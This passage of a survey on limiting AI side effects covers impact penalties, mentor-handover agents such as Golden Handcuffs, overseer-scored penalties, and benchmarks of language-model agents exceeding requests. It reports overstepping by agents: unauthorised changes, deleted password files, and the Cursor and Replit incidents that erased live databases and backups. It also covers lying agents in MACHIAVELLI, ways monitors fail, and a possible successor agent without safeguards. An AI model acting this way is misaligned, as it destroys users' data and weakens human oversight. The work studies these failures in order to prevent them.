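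Planning for the worst case again requires choosing a baseline. Adding a constant to a feature doesn't change which plan maximises expected reward, but it can change which plan has the best worst case. If the starting position counts as zero under every possible reward, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. Comparing each plan with the average features from training worked best in these tests, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right baseline to depend on the situation.

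*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) describes a similar approach for mobile robots. The method estimates the uncertainty in the reward for each kind of terrain, and the robot avoids terrain where that uncertainty is high.

With inverse reward design, Armstrong's rocket would fly gently, but it could not determine how fast it could safely carry urgent medical supplies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution makes their gridworld robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected that robots would need to ask their designers further questions.

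Their model also has to include something close to the true reward. If a robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of these might not express that lava is bad. And the model treats a designer's mistakes as random, but real designers may repeatedly overlook the same things.

### Learning from feedback, within a limit

Asking people works best for side effects that they can see and that do little harm. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe a robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as possible and makes a rug dirty on the way. Their robot collects feedback, learns to predict the side-effect penalty for each action, and then plans again. It chooses the policy π that

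minimises the expected side-effect penalty, subject to V(π) ≥ V\* − δ.

V(π) is the expected task reward, V\* is the highest possible task reward, and δ is the *slack*, the amount of task reward the user will give up to avoid side effects.

If crossing the rug takes 20 seconds and going round it takes 23, a slack of 3 seconds is enough to keep the rug clean. The robot can calculate this by subtracting the time its best plan takes from the time taken by the best plan without any harmful actions. If the detour took 200 seconds, the user might allow less slack than it needs and accept a dirty rug. Saying how many seconds a clean rug is worth is much easier than choosing the weight of an impact penalty. However, the robot will use up all its slack if that reduces the side effects even slightly.

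Saisubramanian and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback in gridworlds. In one set, a robot pushed a box past rugs, and in another, a car drove through puddles and could splash pedestrians.

- *Corrections*, in which a person stops the robot and names an acceptable action, needed the fewest examples.
- *Approval* of individual actions also greatly reduced side effects after about 500 queries. If the person objected only to severe effects, the robot did not learn about mild ones. If the person objected to all of them, the robot couldn't tell which was worse, which mattered when some harm was unavoidable.
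- *Demonstrations* did not always help, even when there were more of them. They gave no information about places the demonstrator didn't visit, and the robot assumed that wherever its own plan differed from the demonstration, its plan was harmful.

The robot also needs to represent the cause of the harm. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of floor from the robot's description of the room, feedback about pushing the box became contradictory, and the robot avoided fewer side effects. In that case, people may do better to change the room, for example by rolling up the rug. The paper also proposes this approach, called *environment shaping*, which doesn't require the robot to learn anything about side effects.

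Feedback can show directly whether a correlation holds. A robot corrected on one rug can avoid other rugs of the same kind. But somebody must already know about the harm or let it happen once, and the method covers only effects that appear immediately and are not catastrophic. A car could learn about puddles this way, but it should learn about fatal crashes this way only in a simulator.

### Handing over control before something unprecedented

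An AI could guard against catastrophes that nobody has seen or described by being pessimistic about anything new and asking for help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an ideal agent of this kind. It starts with a very large set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it acts. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95, then looks for the policy that does best in the worst case across those models.

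The agent also has a *mentor*, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent estimates how much reward the mentor would earn by sampling one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible reward.

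Suppose an event E has never happened. For the true model of the world, μ, there is a slightly longer model μ_E that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Both models fit past data equally well. In the last section, a similar addition to a model of human behaviour let an agent abandon that behaviour as soon as something new happened, but here the addition makes the agent cautious. As long as μ_E is among the models the agent considers, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor, even if nobody has described E or knows that it is harmful.

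Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the initial probability of the true model, and c_E is the initial probability of μ_E divided by w(μ). If w(μ) is 0.1 and c_E is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.999999999. The designers can use a less extreme β if they first let the mentor act for a long time, which usually raises the probability of the true model.

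They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. The agent can do better than the mentor: if heads is worth 1 point, tails is worth half a point and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. The proofs do not show how long this takes.

The results assume that the agent's collections include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, and that a reasonably fast program could detect E from the agent's history. Even if these assumptions hold, building the full agent would take far too much computation.

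### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect with a simpler design. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose, so it avoids anything that might lead to −L.

This agent maximises its ordinary expected reward, without searching for a worst case. If it gives a probability p to receiving −L at every step from now on, its expected discounted reward, scaled to an average per step, is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A mentor takes over whenever this average falls to −1 or below. If L is a million, a p of about two in a million is enough to trigger a handover. A mentor also takes over at random times, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does. The probability of a random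 handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and these handovers gradually become longer.

The *capability theorem* bounds the number of steps from which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than its best mentor's. It assumes that real rewards are never negative and that the agent gives some initial probability to the true environment. Over the first T steps, the number of such steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above zero, so their share falls to zero. This may take a long time, and mentors may be needed often until then. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's settings leave a mentor in control for about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

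The *safety theorem* concerns simple events. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can decide from the agent's history and next action whether E is happening. The theorem implies that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a fixed constant, then the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. The reason is that the agent considers every computable environment, including ones in which E leads to −L for ever. The shorter the description of E, the more probability these environments have. A larger L also makes the agent leave the first several occurrences of E to its mentors, whereas Cohen and Hutter's guarantee ends once E has happened.

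If K(E) + C is 20 bits, L has to be about a million. If it is 100 bits, L has to be about 10³⁰. A program that decides from raw sensor data whether a town's water is still drinkable would presumably need many more bits than that. Raising L also increases the number of handovers. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the safety rule calls for a mentor is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w_μ),

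where γ is the discount factor and w_μ is the initial probability of the true environment. This limit does not grow with time, but if L is a million, γ is 0.99 and w_μ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it is about seven billion steps. The guarantee is therefore most convincing for catastrophes with very short descriptions.

The agent also cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. They hope that neural networks, which like the agent tend to favour simple explanations, could be trained to behave similarly.

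Novelty is a crude sign of danger. A short program can count to a million, so with a large enough L the agent would hand over control at the millionth step even if nothing unusual was happening. If curing a disease required abilities that no mentor had, the agent might never be able to cure it, because the first cure would be as unprecedented as the first disaster. These agents make sure that a mentor is the first to test a correlation, but they don't learn whether an untested one holds.

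The mentor may not know either. Both safety results protect people from a catastrophe only if the mentors would never cause it, even after taking over in situations that other policies created. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

The agent also has only its own history for judging whether an event is new. A fleet of cars could therefore still block ambulances, as in the earlier example, because each car's record might contain nothing unusual enough to make it call a mentor.

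## Do these methods work for language-model agents?

Researchers have tested most of these methods in gridworlds and simulators, but many current agents are language models with tools. Such an agent reads a request, writes a command or a call to a program such as a calendar, reads the result, and continues until it treats the task as finished. Its side effects include deleted files, misdirected emails and changed settings.

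Relative reachability averages over all states of the world, but nobody can list the states of a company's mail system. AUP needs Q-values for its auxiliary rewards. An agent can learn these through practice, as in SafeLife, but few companies would let it practise on their customers' accounts. The agent also can't observe much of what matters, such as whether another copy of a file exists.

Doing nothing is often safer for a language-model agent than for a system driving a moving car, because an agent that hasn't started a task can leave the user's mailbox alone or ask the user a question. But stopping halfway through a database migration may leave both the old and new versions unusable.

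Several parts of the earlier methods still apply. Designers can penalise an agent for departing from a cautious baseline if they can measure the departure with something other than Q-values. They can also treat irreversible actions differently from reversible ones and have the agent refer difficult decisions to a person. The KL penalty in training already keeps a language model near familiar behaviour, but in programming that includes deleting files. Tool calls leave an exact record, so designers can check what the agent did even if they can't observe everything that followed.

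*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a limit based only on the agent's actions. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have a very low risk, regulators could let agents take T actions in a row without human involvement. The proposal aims to prevent human extinction, and it assumes that developers have already excluded any action that is harmful by itself. It offers little protection against ordinary side effects, since a single command can delete a database.

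### How often agents exceed a request

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the record of tool calls to define side effects. For each of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, the researchers listed the changes that the request authorised. If W is the set of changes the agent made and A is the set of authorised ones, the side effects are

W \ A,

meaning everything in W that is not in A. A program finds them by replaying the agent's calls, so nobody has to judge the outcome. For example, a user might ask the agent to reply to a customer about an outage. The reply is in A, but a comment on the linked internal ticket is not.

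The researchers ran 11 language models once on each task. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. The share of runs with an unauthorised change ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. About half of the runs with side effects affected somebody outside the organisation.

Ambiguous requests caused the most problems. In 45 tasks, the request could refer to more than one item, for example when Alice had sent two emails with the same subject. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they made a change without asking. In the other tasks, 8.4% of runs had side effects.

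Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% had side effects. This overstates how often successful agents cause side effects, because the ambiguous tasks have no goal to check, so they automatically count as successful. Excluding those tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

The definition works well in a test because somebody wrote down A for every task. Users don't write such lists, so designers could not simply turn W \ A into an impact penalty for everyday use. The definition also treats a needless comment and an email to the wrong customer as equally serious. People don't always agree about what a request authorises. Three annotators reached a clear majority on 78 disputed changes, and the majority agreed with the program on 72 of them, but the annotators reached no majority on other changes.

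### A penalty built from overseers' scores

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati adapt AUP to agents like these. A main agent gives each possible action a a utility U(s, a) in the current situation s. Several *overseers*, which can be smaller language models, also score each action. The designers choose a cautious baseline action a₀ for each situation. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and for the baseline:

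Δ(s, a) = Σ_i | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀) |.

Here q_i, the score from overseer i, replaces AUP's Q-value. The agent takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a).

Suppose an agent in a text game can lie to a guard or tell the truth. It assigns a utility of 8 to lying and 5 to telling the truth, which is the baseline. Five overseers' scores for the two actions differ by 1, 5, 2, 1 and 3, so the penalty for lying is the sum, 12. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the agent lies when 8 − 12λ > 5, which is when λ is below 0.25.

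The designers don't have to choose λ in advance. They choose a target α for the average loss, where a loss of 1 might mean that the agent broke a rule, and then adjust λ after each step:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α).

ℓ_t is the loss at step t, and η determines how quickly λ changes. If α and η are both 0.1, each lie raises λ by 0.09 and each truthful answer lowers it by 0.01. Starting from zero, the agent lies three times, which brings λ to 0.27. It then tells the truth until λ falls below 0.25 and it lies again. In the long run, it tells one lie for every nine truthful answers, which is the 10% the designers specified.

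The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. Over n steps, λ rises by η times (total loss − αn). This comes from adding up all the updates.
2. Let λ̄ be a weight at which the agent always takes the baseline action. The baseline has no loss, so λ falls whenever it reaches λ̄. It therefore never exceeds λ̄ + η, provided it starts no higher than that.
3. Combining these and dividing by n gives

average loss ≤ α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / n,

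where λ₀ is the starting weight.

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the agent can incur at most 11 losses beyond its target. With a target of 5%, the guaranteed limit is 16% over 100 steps and about 5.1% over 10,000.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which harmful choices often bring rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each assigned one topic, such as harm or honesty. Separate calls to Sonnet counted the ethical violations in each action, and the baseline was the action with the fewest. The table gives the averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

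| Agent | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |

The agent could avoid about two-fifths of its violations without losing reward. At the strictest target, it lost about three-quarters of its advantage over always taking the baseline action. The violation rates were near their targets, although a guarantee over only 100 steps is loose.

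The experiment also gave the agent information that would be hard to obtain elsewhere. A single detector identified the safest action in advance and measured the loss afterwards. With such a detector, designers could forbid any action with more violations than the safest one. In a real mail system, somebody would have to notice each harmful email and report it. Overman and Bayati prove that a limited delay in the reports, or random errors that average out to zero, would weaken the guarantee only slightly, but they don't show that people would notice the harm.

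The theory requires a baseline action that never causes a loss. It also requires the overseers to score every other action differently from the baseline. If they all miss a danger, the penalty is zero whatever λ is.

The method is also poorly suited to rare catastrophes, as its authors acknowledge. The update rule lowers λ until something goes wrong, which is the danger Armstrong and Levinstein saw in gradually lowering the weight on impact. This is acceptable when the harm is a small lie in a game, but if an agent destroys a company's only database, raising λ afterwards doesn't restore the data.

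### Learning which actions cannot be undone

A simpler approach is to label each tool with what it can do. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Alexander Kovalenko and Artem Redchych use four labels. A *pure* tool only calculates, a *read* tool looks something up, a *write* tool makes a change the agent can correct later, and a *destructive* tool makes a change it can't take back. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may read it before the agent can take it back. Before using a destructive tool, the agent should propose the action and wait for the user to agree.

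Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, on correct examples from a simulated office with 18 tools. Before training, the model made 94 destructive tool calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and after training it made none.

They then tested the model in an online shop with 17 tools it had never seen. Training raised its success rate from 74% to 83%, but also raised the number of unconfirmed destructive calls from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. Other selections of training examples led to between 19 and 64 such calls. Two other small models went from 1 or 2 calls to about 40, and a third model went from 2 to 6. The trained models had learned to ask before deleting a meeting, but they often bought things without asking.

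Kovalenko and Redchych trace this to the tools' names. The model wasn't given the labels during the main training, so it could learn to ask before using certain named tools without learning what those tools had in common. The problem resembles the lava example, in which two sensors agreed in training and then diverged. In the office, a tool's name predicted perfectly whether the agent should ask, but the names in the shop were new. When the researchers put the labels in the tool descriptions and varied some of the names, the number of unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19.

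A rule outside the model could use the labels more reliably by blocking every call labelled destructive until a person approves it. This works for tools with a single purpose. But a coding agent usually has a general command line, which can list files or erase a disk. One label for the whole tool would either block harmless commands or let dangerous ones through.

### Inferring hidden dangers from one-bit warnings

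Designers who can't label the dangers in advance might still be able to warn the agent after it does something dangerous. Víctor Gallego's *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tests whether a language model can work out a general rule from such warnings. The agent plans a series of moves and learns which steps were dangerous, but not why. After a few attempts it writes a short list of rules, which is added to its instructions for the next round. The model's parameters stay the same.

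Gallego tested agents on five of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, with three rounds of three attempts. In the box world, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually learned within one or two rounds to push the box sideways instead of into the corner, which raised their true reward from 35 to 43. One rule they wrote was that entering the box's square from the north is dangerous but entering from the west is safe. The agents also learned to avoid all warnings in five text versions of the problems, including one about a database migration.

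For comparison, other agents revised their instructions using only the visible reward. In a boat race where the agent should travel clockwise, Claude did so before revising its instructions. Afterwards, it usually went the wrong way, and its median true reward fell from 20 to −10. Revising instructions from experience therefore made the agent less safe when the experience contained no information about safety.

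False warnings did moderate harm, lowering average performance by 15% when half of all harmless steps also produced a warning. The loss was 59% in a world where a supervisor, when present, punishes a short cut that the agent should always avoid. That world was difficult even without false warnings. The paper's text reports that Claude reached the best true reward of 41, but its results table gives a median of 25.

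Gallego did not test missed warnings, which he expects to be worse. The agent also has to do something dangerous before it can receive a warning. This is acceptable for pushing boxes, and perhaps for practising on a copy of a database, but it is the opposite of the Golden Handcuffs design, in which a mentor tries anything new first. The source of the warnings must also recognise danger. In these tests, a program calculated the warnings from the true reward.

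### Stopping when unsure

Another option is to tell the agent to stop when it can't be confident that an action is safe. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language-model set-ups and 144 scenarios. Another language model simulated the tools, which included bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The requests were harmless but left out important details. For example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

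One version of the instructions didn't mention quitting, and a second told the agent it could quit. A third told it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action, or if it needed more information to act safely. A language model rated each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17, while the explicit duty to quit raised it by 0.40. In the Bitcoin example, the agent with permission to quit noticed that the address was ambiguous but sent the money anyway, while the agent with the duty to quit asked which address to use.

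The models responded very differently to the explicit duty:

| Model | Quit rate | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Average helpfulness fell by 0.03 across all the models, but this combines a fall of about 0.10 for the proprietary models with a small rise for the open ones, several of which hardly ever quit. The fall was also small because every scenario left out something important and most of the agents had scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, whereas an agent that quit 72% of ordinary office tasks would be of little use.

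*Task Success Is Not Enough* gives a better idea of how much caution reduces task success in routine work. On 115 of its tasks, the researchers told three models to get confirmation before making changes. Side effects fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The drop in success might be smaller if a person were there to answer the agent's questions.

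### Written rules

Developers also publish general rules about side effects. In September 2025, OpenAI added guidance on autonomous work to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The agent should stay within a scope agreed with the user, including which side effects are acceptable and when to stop and ask. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, because a mistake can spread further when the AI works by itself.

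Both documents leave the model to judge what a user would accept, so they need no numerical measure of impact, but they depend on the model recognising when an action is destructive or outside the agreed scope. The experiments in this section tested instructions in a prompt, so they don't measure how well models follow either document.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Overeager Coding Agents* how much difference an explicit rule can make. They tested four coding products with six models in 500 scenarios. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish, project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some passwords. In the paper's example, three of the four products deleted the passwords.

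Each scenario had two versions, one with a statement of what the agent was allowed to change and one without it. On a set of matched scenarios, the product Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. For every model that the researchers compared across products, the rate was 12 to 17 percentage points higher without the statement.

A precise rule can therefore prevent most of this behaviour. But a user who could write that rule would already have thought of the passwords, so they would no longer be an unstated objective for that user. Qu and colleagues think the version without the statement is the better test, because the agent has to infer the limits instead of looking them up.

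The software around the model mattered even more than the statement. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, exceeded its scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. A developer can therefore greatly reduce side effects without improving the model's judgement, though this means more interruptions.

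### What an impact limit would have had to detect

Similar failures have happened outside tests. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased PocketOS's live database while migrating it. The backup was on the same storage volume, so the agent erased that too. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task.

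Relative reachability would in principle give the PocketOS deletion a large penalty, because no later action by the agent could restore the data. But this requires the agent's world model to include the facts that the database was live and that the only backup was on the same volume. If the model included a separate backup, the method would treat the deletion as reversible and the penalty would be small. Overseers who saw only the proposed command could also mistake the deletion for a reversible one.

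A limit based on familiar behaviour could also fail to prevent this deletion. Engineers often delete old data during a migration, so the command might be common in a record of their work. The deletion was unusual because of where the backup was, which might not be clear from the command.

A rule requiring approval for every destructive command could have stopped the agent without identifying the database as important, but the person approving the command would still have had to know, or find out, what it would erase. The company could also have kept a backup that the agent had no permission to delete, which is a form of the environment shaping that Saisubramanian and colleagues proposed. The backup would have protected the data even if neither the agent nor its supervisor had recognised the danger.
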